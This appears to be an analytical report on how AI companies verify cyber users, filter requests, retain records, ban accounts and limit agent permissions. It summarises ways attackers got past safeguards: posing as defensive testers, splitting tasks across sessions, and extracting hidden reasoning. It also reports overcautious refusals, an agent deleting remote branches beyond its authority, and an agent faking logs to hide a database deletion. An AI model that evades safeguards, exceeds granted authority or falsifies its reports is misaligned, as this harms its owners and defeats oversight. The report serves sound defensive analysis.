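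| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

(An exploit is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability.)

An individual applying for Defense Access needs a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation supplies its legal name, address and registration number, and describes its security work.

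Red Team Access also requires evidence of skill. A penetration-testing firm can show a recent credit in the public catalogue of software flaws, a testing accreditation, or full membership of an international forum of security teams. A smaller firm without any of these needs at least a year of business registration, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent report or client reference. Companies' in-house teams must also confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

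Specialized applicants have to show that they are authorised to test critical systems and explain what they can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews every such application with the US government.

The account rules get stricter with each tier. Users in the Defense tier need a second login factor, and their organisations must replace API keys, the passwords that software uses, at least every seven days. From 15 December, these users will need a login method that resists phishing, and Anthropic will no longer accept long-lived keys. The upper two tiers also require company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network traffic and background checks on staff. Specialized Access adds single sign-on and malware protection on devices.

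Anthropic asks applicants to attest to these measures, so it relies on employers to be truthful about background checks. It enforces some other rules automatically. For example, if an organisation using the API exceeds its user limit, all of its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit.

A user limit might help because each extra account gives attackers another chance to get in. Suppose, for illustration, that attackers have a 1% chance of taking over any given account in a year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one takeover is then 22% for 25 users (1 − 0.99²⁵), 53% for 75, and more than 99% for 500. Better login security helps even more. If it cuts the chance per account to 0.1%, the risk for 75 users falls from 53% to 7%.

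Anthropic bans some activity in every tier:

- mass destruction of data or devices
- denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system until it stops working
- damage in the physical world
- extortion
- election interference
- any request with a stated malicious purpose

The last ban is easy to evade, since a criminal can just leave the purpose out.

Approval covers only an organisation's own security work. A firm that wants to serve customers must apply again for each service or product. Anthropic accepts managed services, in which the firm's staff use Claude and give the customer a finished report. It also accepts defensive products whose customers can neither direct the model nor see its raw output. It does not yet accept products that let customers write prompts. These rules avoid the problem of the hidden end user that arises with routers, because no unknown customer gives the model instructions.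 A firm that serves customers without approval can lose its access.

### The two designs compared

| | OpenAI, Daybreak | Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program |
|---|---|---|
| How it began | Identity checks for many individuals | About 40 selected organisations |
| What a higher tier unlocks | Reduced refusals on newer models, and separate cyber models | More kinds of security work on the same models |
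| Individuals | Blue only, with a few exceptions | Defense Access only |
| Evidence for the upper tiers | General factors, such as identity, risk and intended use | A published list of acceptable documents |
| Limit on users | No published number | 75 and 25 in the upper tiers |
| Serving customers | Separate partner programme | Separate approval for each product or service |
| After a rejection | No retries or appeals, as of August | May reapply after seven days |

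The two companies' access policies differed widely in April and have since become more alike. Anthropic now admits individual researchers, while OpenAI reserves its strongest cyber model for customers it approves one by one. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) describes the partner programme, launched in June, which lets vetted security companies use OpenAI's models in what they sell. Both companies therefore reach many defenders through a smaller number of suppliers.

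Anthropic's design is closer to Wybitul's, because a tier allows certain categories of work and leaves the safeguards in other subjects, such as biology, unchanged. Applicants can also tell from the published list whether they are likely to qualify. OpenAI weighs, among other things, an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which is hard to reconcile with the objective criteria it promised in April.

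### What the programmes have achieved

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published the figures that would show whether verification works. OpenAI's "thousands" and "hundreds" described a planned expansion, and the company has not reported how many users now hold Blue or Red access. Anthropic has not said how many users are in its three tiers. Neither company reports how many applicants it rejects, how many of those were genuine defenders, or how many approved users it has caught abusing their access.

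That last figure would be the most useful, preferably reported as suspensions per 1,000 verified accounts, alongside the same rate for ordinary accounts using similar models. A low rate would still be ambiguous, because it could mean that few verified users misbehave or that the company rarely catches them.

Waiting times are almost as unclear. Anthropic publishes target times but not actual ones, and acknowledges that Red Team reviews are running late because of high demand. OpenAI says only that the identity check may be quick and that the rest of the wait depends on its review. One researcher wrote on the software security site AppSec Santa (2026) that Claude blocked their work in the morning and Anthropic approved them that afternoon. However, this was under the earlier single-tier programme, and one applicant's experience is weak evidence of how long others wait.

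There is more evidence on defensive results. In *Anthropic is drawing a brighter line around “legit” cyber use*, the blogger claudenews (2026) repeats Anthropic's figure of 129,000 verified vulnerabilities found by Glasswing partners, and points out that verified flaws have not necessarily been fixed. Two days after it announced the new tiers, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. The figure also has no baseline. The partners included some of the world's largest technology companies, which would have found many flaws without Mythos.

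OpenAI reports that its researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two previously unknown flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, and that Google fixed the one that gave an attacker a way in. This shows what experts can do with the model, but these experts were OpenAI's own staff, so it is not a result of the access programme.

Wrongful refusals are clearly common, though nobody has counted them across the industry. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders faced high refusal rates from frontier models. Even approved users were sometimes refused. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive model OpenAI offered in the spring, completed only 57.3% of the company's advanced test requests, and researchers complained about persistent refusals. Its successor completed 95.0%, a large improvement for the people who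 can get access to it. Anthropic also warns approved users to expect some blocks on permitted work.

### Front companies and stolen accounts

Criminals can buy stolen identity documents, and a government's hackers can set up a real company. To qualify through Anthropic's route for small testing firms, for example, an attacker would need to register a business, wait a year, describe its services on a website, employ two certified testers and produce a plausible client reference. That would deter most fraudsters, but a well-funded group could do it, or might find it quicker to buy an existing firm.

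Anthropic prefers evidence it can confirm independently, such as a public registry or an accreditor's own page, and says a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. This works well against forged documents but does little against a front company whose papers are all genuine. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* suggests deeper checks on customers with ties to high-risk jurisdictions, like those banks already make, though a competent front company would hide those ties.

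Stolen accounts are easier to deal with. Under Anthropic's current Defense rules, a thief who copies an API key can use it for at most a week. Since September, OpenAI has required individual Daybreak users to use a hardware security key, which defeats most password theft. Neither measure stops an approved employee who decides to attack a former client, so the provider has to detect that from the account's behaviour.

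Verification may not keep out the most capable attackers, but it can make access slow and expensive for everyone else, and it gives investigators a name and a company if the model is misused. Whether that is enough depends on how much the model adds to what an attacker could already do. Intelligence agencies employ skilled hackers, so they may gain relatively little, whereas a small criminal gang might gain a great deal and is much more likely to fail the checks.

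### Independent and foreign researchers

Many security researchers work alone, and both companies keep them out of the upper tiers. An independent researcher can use Claude Mythos for defensive work under Defense Access, but cannot get Red Team Access even with years of published discoveries. The usual alternatives are to join a firm or start one. Anthropic's reasons are probably practical, since a lone applicant has no employer to run background checks or manage devices. But those measures are mostly evidence that an organisation is well run, and a solo researcher with a long public record may pose less risk than a new employee at an accredited firm.

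Foreign researchers face further obstacles. Wybitul warns that a certificate-based scheme excludes people in countries that don't issue the certificates, and suggests that providers review these applicants by hand until they can agree on equivalents with regional authorities. Anthropic reduces the problem by accepting national identity cards and several international certifications. But *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, notes that before October only some vetted American organisations could use Mythos 5.1. Defenders elsewhere had to wait for access, and attackers were free to act in the meantime.

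Choosing who gets access also affects competition. Axios reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. A security company with access may find flaws that its rivals cannot, and the AI companies earn money from those they admit. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters in April that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers", but OpenAI now requires separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, which comes close to doing that.

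The companies' best reply is to provide some benefits without giving access to the model. Anthropic set up a $35 million fund of Claude credits for organisations that help to secure open-source software, whose maintainers are often volunteers. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for essential services. These programmes help with cost, which is a barrier for a water company or a small hospital. But a subsidy doesn't help a skilled researcher who can pay but doesn't qualify for access.

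### Privacy

*Cybersécurité et IA* (2026), from the French technology site LeMagIT, describes specialists in these programmes as accepting closer surveillance in return for fewer filters. Anthropic requires most members to agree to data retention before joining. Retention is more sensitive than usual in security work because a tester's conversations may describe unrepaired flaws in a client's systems. If the provider stores those conversations with the tester's verified name and employer, anyone who steals the data learns where the flaws are and whose systems contain them.

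Wybitul recommends clear privacy policies and tools that let a provider study usage without exposing individual conversations. These tools are better suited to research into general patterns than to investigating a suspected attack, when somebody has to read what a particular user wrote. A provider could reduce the privacy risk by storing identity documents separately from conversations and linking them only during an investigation. Having an outside company check identities, as OpenAI does with Persona, could help keep the two apart, although that company then holds documents that somebody could steal.

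### Losing access

Anthropic says it can review, narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It has good reason to want this power, since a month's notice would give a criminal who had slipped through the checks another month to misuse the model. But the company alone decides whether a violation has occurred, and a testing firm that has built its business on Claude could lose its main tool because of a misunderstanding.

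In August, OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process and removed access to Daybreak Blue from the individual accounts affected. It apologised and invited some of the users to apply again, but did not guarantee approval. It did not say how many people had lost access. Anyone who failed the normal verification process could not retry or appeal, and support staff could not overturn or explain the decision.

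OpenAI has some reason to keep explanations vague, because telling fraudsters exactly why an application failed would help them improve the next one. But that does not justify refusing all appeals. A provider could suspend an account immediately, then have a reviewer who was not involved in the decision examine the evidence, without revealing its detection methods to the applicant. This would give wrongly suspended defenders a way to regain access.

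## Filters, stored records and account bans

Most customers never apply for verified access, and some who pass the checks will still misuse a model, so providers also monitor how people use it. A filter screens each request as it arrives and can stop a harmful answer before anyone reads it. A provider that keeps records can also judge an account on weeks of activity, which is slower but gives it much more evidence.

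### Why weeks of records reveal more

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 1 requester in 1,000 is malicious, and that malicious users are three times as likely as honest ones to ask a certain kind of question about viruses. One such question raises the chance that the person is malicious from 0.1% to only 0.3%. Ten different such questions from one account multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, and raise the chance to about 98%.

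This calculation treats every question as separate evidence. An honest virologist might ask all ten in a week, so the true figure would be lower, perhaps much lower. But a filter that discards each question after checking it never gets beyond 0.3%. A provider with full records does no better if the person spreads the questions over ten accounts, unless something such as a shared payment card or network address links the accounts.

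Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, splitting the work across sessions so that no single session revealed its purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong.

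In another case, a procurement manager in Moscow asked for supplier lists, price enquiries and tender documents. Any trading company might make these requests, but together they amounted to a scheme to get European goods past trade controls.

Misuse can look innocent even in a complete conversation. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played over 4,700 invented people. The studio told users that everyone on the apps was human, and in two weeks of April 2026 these characters talked to at least 25,000 of them. The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary companion app. No filter on the conversations would detect the fraud, because the studio made the false claim in its advertising.

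### How a filter works

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a two-stage cybersecurity filter. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes on whatever looks related to cybersecurity. A separate language model, which takes more compute to run, then examines only that traffic. The system combines the two results to decide whether to block the conversation.

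Anthropic trained the filter on harmful exchanges, imitations of the jailbreaks it was most worried about, and attacks generated by its automated testing. It gave extra weight to long tasks by agents, since these make large-scale abuse possible. The filter can use earlier steps in the same task, but it can't compare the task with the user's earlier activity under another name.

What to block is partly a policy decision. Fable 5.1 will look for vulnerabilities in source code, the form in which programmers write software, but not in compiled programs. Anthropic blocks searches of compiled programs because it considers the technique more often used for attack. The block also affects some honest researchers who study compiled programs.

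### What happens after a flag

A provider can respond to a flag in several ways, which differ mainly in how much they cost a user who has done nothing wrong:

| Response | Example | What an innocent user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Block the request | The default for Fable 5 through the API | One answer |
| Send it to a weaker model | Fable 5 in Anthropic's apps | Some quality |
| Slow the account | A lower limit on requests per hour | Time |
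| Ask for identification | Anthropic, when it suspects resale or use from an unsupported country | Some privacy, or the account if they can't comply |
| Suspend or ban the account | OpenAI, for repeated suspicious cybersecurity requests | The service, sometimes for a whole firm |
| Report to the authorities | Anthropic, after serious cases | Possibly an investigation |

A provider's response to suspected misuse should depend on the strength of the evidence. It should not ban an account over a 0.3% chance of misuse, but giving the user a slightly worse answer may be reasonable. Slowing an account does little against someone who needs a single dangerous answer, but it would hinder an automated attack much more, because such attacks can involve thousands of requests.

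OpenAI's cybersecurity suspensions last seven days, and a customer who thinks the company has made a mistake can ask support to restore access sooner. OpenAI says that when an operator identifies its end users, human review and warnings come before the company cuts off an individual.

According to the Fable 5 system card, Anthropic's apps automatically redirect a flagged request to the latest Opus model and tell the user which model answered. The API blocks the request by default and returns a reason. Developers can instead choose automatic redirection or write their own software to retry with another model.

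Telling users about a redirection is fair to honest people, but it also shows attackers that the filter caught the request, so they can reword it and try again. Anthropic charges for some blocked requests partly to discourage this. When the filter blocks a request before any output, Anthropic still bills the customer if the block concerned biology, the copying of Claude's outputs, or the development of rival frontier models, the categories with the fewest false alarms as of September 2026. In other categories, such requests are free. The charges may discourage repeated attempts somewhat, but they would barely affect a well-funded attacker.

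Redirection also protects people only if the weaker model is safe enough. Anthropic found that its filters fired consistently on its cyber skills tests, so Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on them. That keeps Fable's extra skill from attackers. But every cyber operation in Anthropic's September threat report ran on Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, so an attacker limited to Opus can still do serious damage.

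The evidence from biology is more encouraging. One researcher outside the United States spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals. Filters blocked such high-risk work on stronger models, so the researcher used Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these models gave mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design, and much less help than a stronger model would have given.

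### How often filters stop harmless requests

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked because it thought a single successful misuse in biology might be catastrophic. Waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months, so Anthropic chose to frustrate biologists for a while so that everyone else could use Fable.

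In August it rewrote the rules that teach the filter what to allow, consulted experts and retrained the filter. Redirections in biology fell by about 85% in its tests. Questions about symptoms or laboratory results now usually reach Fable, while professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design still does not. The 85% figure is relative, so it doesn't show how many harmless questions the filter still catches. If the old filter redirected 40 of every 100 harmless questions, the new one would redirect 6; if it redirected 90, the new one would redirect 13 or 14.

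*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56% in independent tests affected by its safeguards. Such a large fall suggests that the testers counted blocked questions as wrong, since Opus would have answered many of them correctly.

In the same article's results for Agents' Last Exam, a test for agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself. The score was 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. These scores imply that about 15% of the tasks were diverted. Difficult science and programming tasks are far more common in benchmarks than in ordinary traffic, so most users would have had a smaller share of their requests diverted.

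Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* acknowledges that a new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic expected Fable 5.1 to raise significantly fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, though still more than Opus 5. OpenAI expects its own cyber safeguards to affect "only a small portion of traffic". These statements don't give the percentage of harmless requests in everyday use that a filter stops, which is the figure a customer would most want.

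### Thirty days of records

Providers can run filters without long-term storage, but they need stored records to judge an account over weeks. This longer-term monitoring conflicts with zero data retention, an arrangement under which the provider keeps no record of a customer's requests and answers. Banks, hospitals and law firms often insist on zero data retention because they handle confidential information.

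Anthropic retains the results of its safety classifiers even for customers with zero data retention, so it can count how many times an account has set off a filter. It normally can't read what the account asked, and requests that never set off a filter aren't counted. OpenAI compensates for the limited records by blocking individual suspicious requests from these customers, sometimes in the middle of an answer, in addition to the account limits it applies to everyone.

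When Anthropic released Fable 5, it decided to keep prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days on every platform that offered them. *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* describes the rule, which took effect on 9 June 2026. It made no difference to consumers, because Anthropic already stored their conversations, but it did affect organisations that had negotiated zero data retention.

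CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that the requirement had kept banks, healthcare providers and law firms from adopting the models, partly because of European data protection law. That law lets a company store personal data only if it can justify doing so, and many of these firms also follow stricter professional rules. Taking on a supplier that stores sensitive data can also require a firm to notify every client and rewrite contracts.

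In September Anthropic announced a compromise, which it had designed with more than 100 customers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes how it works:

1. The customer stores its requests and Claude's answers in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys.
2. Automated systems examine a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as the development of cyberattacks or the use of stolen login details.
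3. If they find a suspicious pattern, they send an alert to the customer.
4. The customer's own staff investigate. No one at Anthropic has to read the conversations.

The alerts, which Anthropic calls Safety Cases, contain no prompts or answers, according to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026). On Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud company runs the monitoring and the data never leaves its systems. Anthropic charges nothing, but customers pay for storage. They also have to find people to deal with the alerts, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

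The system is not yet generally available. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reported on 23 November that enterprise customers could now keep the records on their own servers. Two days later Pogorelec described the system as a public beta for eligible organisations that did not yet support Microsoft Foundry. While eligible customers waited, Anthropic gave them zero data retention on Fable 5 and 5.1, so for most of the autumn they had the privacy without the new monitoring. The 30-day rule still applies to non-enterprise subscribers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*.

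### When the customer is the one misusing the model

Sending alerts to the customer makes sense when the customer is a bank. If a thief has stolen the bank's API key, or one of its agents has started breaking into other systems, the bank will want to know so it can act. But if the customer is planning an attack, an alert lets it know that its activity was detected, and it can change its methods.

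Anthropic did not say in its announcement whether it would hear about such an alert, or what it would do if a customer ignored one. Its filters still check each request, and it decides which organisations are eligible. A large regulated bank is also an unlikely front for criminals. The risk will probably grow if Anthropic extends the system to many smaller companies, or to services that pass on their own customers' requests.

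OpenAI has been developing an alternative that handles dishonest customers better. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) described it in August, when OpenAI was testing it with early customers under the name Private Safety Processing. It also looks for patterns across interactions without exposing prompts or answers, but it sends a narrow warning signal to OpenAI, which a dishonest customer could not simply delete. OpenAI would still have to decide whether to suspend someone based on evidence its staff could not read, so it might need the customer's cooperation to find out whether the warning was false.

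Storing each customer's records separately might create another gap. An attacker could steal API keys from three companies and use them in turn. If the monitoring examines only one company's records at a time, each check would cover only a third of the evidence. Anthropic argued for retention by saying that detection has to compare activity across accounts, but the new system may not let it compare activity across customers.

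Some users have already used zero data retention to conceal their requests. In May 2026 Anthropic's biology filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, in ways that could make it more transmissible and better at evading immunity. They planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where it doesn't offer Claude. The platform sent its traffic through American servers and used a zero-retention service to hide the content.

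Anthropic banned the accounts it had found and worked with partners to take down the relays. The operator returned within days, and the platform's users kept reaching Claude through companies with zero data retention. Anthropic does not allege that these scientists meant harm, since the same research could lead to better vaccines. It presents the case as a reason to keep records. Its customers were resisting that policy, so Anthropic had an interest in making this argument. Still, the filter had blocked the original request, and Anthropic discovered the platform only by investigating further.

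### Three operations and how they ended

Anthropic's best-known case is an espionage campaign that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) dates the first detection of suspicious activity to mid-September 2025 but gives no start date for the campaign. The attackers told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security firm and was carrying out defensive tests. They also split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless on their own.

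The group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and succeeded in a few. Claude did 80–90% of the work, including searching for valuable databases, writing attack code and sorting stolen data. It sometimes made up login details or presented public information as secret, so the attackers could not rely on it completely. Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the operation, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying victims, but some attacks had succeeded before it stopped the campaign.

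Banning accounts is less effective when the attacker is using someone else's. In spring 2026, a single French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks for a month, using only stolen API keys. The attacker's software found exposed keys and rotated between them, so its traffic blended in with that of the keys' owners. The activist got into at least 14 of 42 targets and took between 12 and 26 gigabytes of data, including party donor records and students' applications, some of them from minors. Anthropic does not explain how it discovered the operation. Cancelling a stolen key stops the thief from using it, but it also interrupts the owner's business, and the thief may have other keys.

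In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to produce pro-Russian stories for a radio station, which broadcast them daily and concealed their origin. Claude refused to name real people as militants, so the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources. Anthropic identified the network after a tip from INPACT and All Eyes on Wagner, groups that investigate Russian influence, and then removed the account. It does not say how long the operation ran. Forrester's *Anthropic Catches Attackers Using Agents In The Act* argues that only AI vendors have sufficient visibility into this sort of misuse. That may be true of what happens inside the model, but in this case outsiders noticed the results before Anthropic identified the network.

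### Copying Claude through fake accounts

Some customers want a model's answers to train a rival model. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and developers often do it legitimately with their own models. Anthropic calls large, covert campaigns to copy a model without permission "illicit distillation". Anthropic and OpenAI both object that the copies lack the original's safeguards, and both have a commercial motive to object.

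Since February 2026, Anthropic has attributed campaigns of this kind to seven Chinese AI developers. It gives totals for five of them. The daily averages below are calculated from those totals, taking May to July as 92 days:

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
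| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 850 per account, which might stand out. Moonshot's traffic would have been much harder to spot. In one ten-day period, the company passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. If it used them evenly, each account sent fewer than six requests a day, which is less than many ordinary users send, and a per-account limit would have missed them.

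Those customers believed they were using Moonshot's own model, Kimi. Moonshot showed them Claude's answers and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. It also recovered Claude's hidden reasoning, which Claude produces before answering. Anthropic's API returns a coded reference to this reasoning instead of the full text. Moonshot saved the reference, opened a new session and got Claude to convert the reference back into text.

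Anthropic now looks for technical signs that accounts belong to the same network and tries to identify the organisation behind them, because banning them one at a time achieves little. When it banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. Anthropic also uses filters to look for attempts to extract its models' abilities. Claude now summarises its reasoning, which makes the text less useful for training. Copiers had exposed the reasoning by altering the earlier messages it depends on, which new API accounts can no longer do with Fable 5.1.

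These measures seem to have had some effect. Zhipu stopped trying to copy Fable's cyber skills after the safeguards spoiled its results, and switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model. But the 151 million exchanges show that Alibaba kept copying for months while Anthropic was banning its accounts.

### The misuse that nobody counted

All these numbers are companies' own counts of the misuse they caught. If Anthropic bans twice as many accounts, misuse may have doubled, or Anthropic may have become better at finding it. The published cases are also unrepresentative, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel ones it had found.

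The same difficulty affects the report's most reassuring result. Apart from one case of copying, Anthropic found no malicious use of Fable or Mythos in the operations it investigated. The safeguards may well explain this, but Fable had been on sale for less than three of the nine months the report covers, and skilled attackers would be the hardest to catch.

Outside testing has so far concentrated on the filters. Anthropic says that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards on Fable 5 and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is useful evidence about individual requests and jailbreaks, but much weaker evidence about whether Anthropic would notice a group spreading its work across 50 accounts for two months.

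An auditor could estimate a provider's detection rate by staging misuse. Suppose outside testers ran 100 harmless imitations of attack campaigns without telling the provider's investigators which accounts were theirs, and the investigators caught 60. The estimated detection rate would be 60%, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. If the provider had also banned 300 real operations of the same kind that year, the true total would be around 500, and the provider would have missed about 200. The estimated rate would be too high if real attackers were more careful than the testers. The Frontier Model Forum's list of ways to assess safeguards includes outside red teams (testers who play the attacker) and exercises that pit attackers against defenders.

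Auditors would learn less from reading a random sample of unflagged accounts, because serious misuse is rare. If they examined 10,000 of these accounts and found no misuse, the true rate could still be as high as 0.03%, or 30,000 undetected offenders on a service with 100 million accounts. A random sample of banned accounts would be more useful because it would show how often the provider bans innocent people, which threat reports leave out.

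Auditors could also examine the evidence behind claims such as those against Alibaba and Moonshot, which outsiders must now take largely on trust. Both checks would require someone to read customers' conversations, under strict confidentiality rules. Staged campaigns avoid the need to read customers' conversations because the auditors write the conversations themselves.

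## What an AI agent may do without asking

Filters, stored records and bans mostly target people who set out to misuse a model. An agent can also cause harm while working for an honest owner, because it acts through the owner's accounts and may do more than the owner allowed. An outsider may also trick it into using those accounts for a crime.

Delegated authority is what a user has allowed an agent to do, which can differ from what the agent is able to do and what it judges helpful. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A user asked it to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program). The agent listed the branches on a remote server, picked out those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. It had the access to do this, and deleting them looked helpful. But the user may have meant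 only the branches on their own computer, in which case the agent had no authority to delete the ones on the server.

### Settings for connected apps

Users and employers can set some limits in advance. Some settings decide which files, accounts and networks an agent can reach, while others decide which actions need approval and how long an approval lasts. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four levels for apps that a user connects, such as email or a calendar:

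| Setting | Reading information | Low-risk changes | Higher-risk changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always ask | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| Allow read actions | Goes ahead | Asks | Asks |
| Allow low-risk actions | Usually goes ahead | Goes ahead | May ask or refuse |
| Allow all actions | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |

OpenAI's examples of actions that may need extra review include sending an email, deleting a file, changing who can see a document and buying something. Users can't normally choose "Allow all actions" for their whole account, though it may be available for a single app.

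When ChatGPT asks for approval, "Allow once" covers only the current action, while "Always allow" also covers future actions without further prompts. OpenAI doesn't offer "Always allow" to people in employer-managed workspaces or for actions that need additional safety review. If a user later switches an app back to "Always ask", ChatGPT can still reach the account until the user disconnects the app separately.

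### The argument for limits outside the model

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that developers are trying to make agents safe with a method that suits only chatbots. Their argument runs as follows:

1. When a model only writes text, any harm is in the text. A developer can therefore train the model to recognise harmful text and withhold it.
2. When an agent acts, the harm depends on whether the action uses more authority than the user granted. It also depends on whether the instruction came from the user or from someone else.
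3. The text that the model reads doesn't contain these facts.
4. Training can therefore teach the model only surface signs of danger, such as suspicious words.
5. Something outside the model, which holds a record of what the user granted, has to check each action before it happens.

In Li and Zhao's notation, *auth*(*a*) is the authority that an action *a* uses, and *A* is the authority that the user granted. The action stays within its limits only if all the authority it uses was granted, or *auth*(*a*) ⊆ *A*. Suppose a user lets an agent read one folder, and the agent finds the right document by searching the whole account. Li and Zhao would count this as a failure, but the agent would get full marks on a test that only counts correct refusals, because the task succeeded and nobody asked for anything malicious.

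They support the argument with results from three earlier studies. In one, a model trained to resist malicious instructions obeyed a planted request to delete a user's account, which was presented as part of routine testing. Attacks of this kind succeeded 78% of the time. The original model, without that training, refused. Models with such training also failed at the first step of 47–77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the original. Another study found that frontier models without the extra training used no more authority than they needed in under 15% of requests. One reason was that broad tools often require fewer details than narrow ones, which makes them easier to use.

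These results are good evidence that some kinds of safety training backfire, but two of the premises are too strong. The first does not hold for dual-use requests, since the text of a phishing email can be harmless in itself. The third conflicts with Li and Zhao's example, because the original model refused to delete the account after reading the same text. That text must have contained a sign that the request was wrong, and better training might teach a model to use these signs more reliably.

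### Telling the model its limits

One objection is that a user can write the limits into the prompt. Models often keep to such limits, and sometimes respond to much weaker hints. In one test, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company. When Anthropic re-ran parts of the session with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

Ng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, reply that training gives a model a tendency, while software around the model can enforce a rule. A model that usually asks before deleting files may not ask in a situation unlike those in its training. A permission system that holds every deletion for approval works the same way in unfamiliar situations. They don't want to rely on one rule either. In their example of an agent that fixes bugs:

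- the agent works in a closed environment with no network access
- it can read, edit and test code freely, but needs a person's approval to delete files or publish changes
- it can write only to certain folders
- a monitor looks for suspicious sequences of actions and can undo them

Most of these limits still apply if something misleads the model. Ng and colleagues would also require the agent to prove that it has finished. They cite a coding agent that deleted a database and then created 4,000 fake users and false logs to hide the deletion. Comparing the database with an earlier copy would have shown that the agent's report was false, but only a limit already in place could have prevented the deletion.

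Ng and colleagues also reviewed 52 publicly reported incidents involving AI agents and language models from 2016 to January 2026. They judged that working controls around the model could have fully prevented 40 and reduced the harm in 11. But a missing control is easy to name after an incident, and they assumed that each control would have worked. Some of the incidents involved ordinary chatbots. They present the survey as evidence of a recurring pattern, not as proof about each case.

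Both papers leave open the difficult problem of specifying what the user has permitted, which Li and Zhao acknowledge. Software can easily enforce a rule like "never delete a branch on the server", but someone has to decide what "clean up old branches" includes before software can enforce it. The system can ask the user or have another model interpret the request.

### Why people stop reading approval prompts

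Claude Code originally asked the user, by default, to approve every file write and every shell command (a typed instruction to the computer), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Users approved 93% of these prompts by Anthropic's earlier count, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are safe. But the rarity of dangerous commands helps explain why people stop reading. Suppose a developer gets 200 prompts a day and 1 in 10,000 is dangerous. Reading each for ten seconds would take about 33 minutes a day, or nearly 28 hours for every dangerous command. People do pay attention to some requests. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval.

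Anthropic tested whether users reject dangerous commands when asked to approve them, using 1,053 paid testers working on a coding task. Partway through, each tester was asked to approve a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more approval prompts. Auto mode, in which a classifier instead of the user reviews the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

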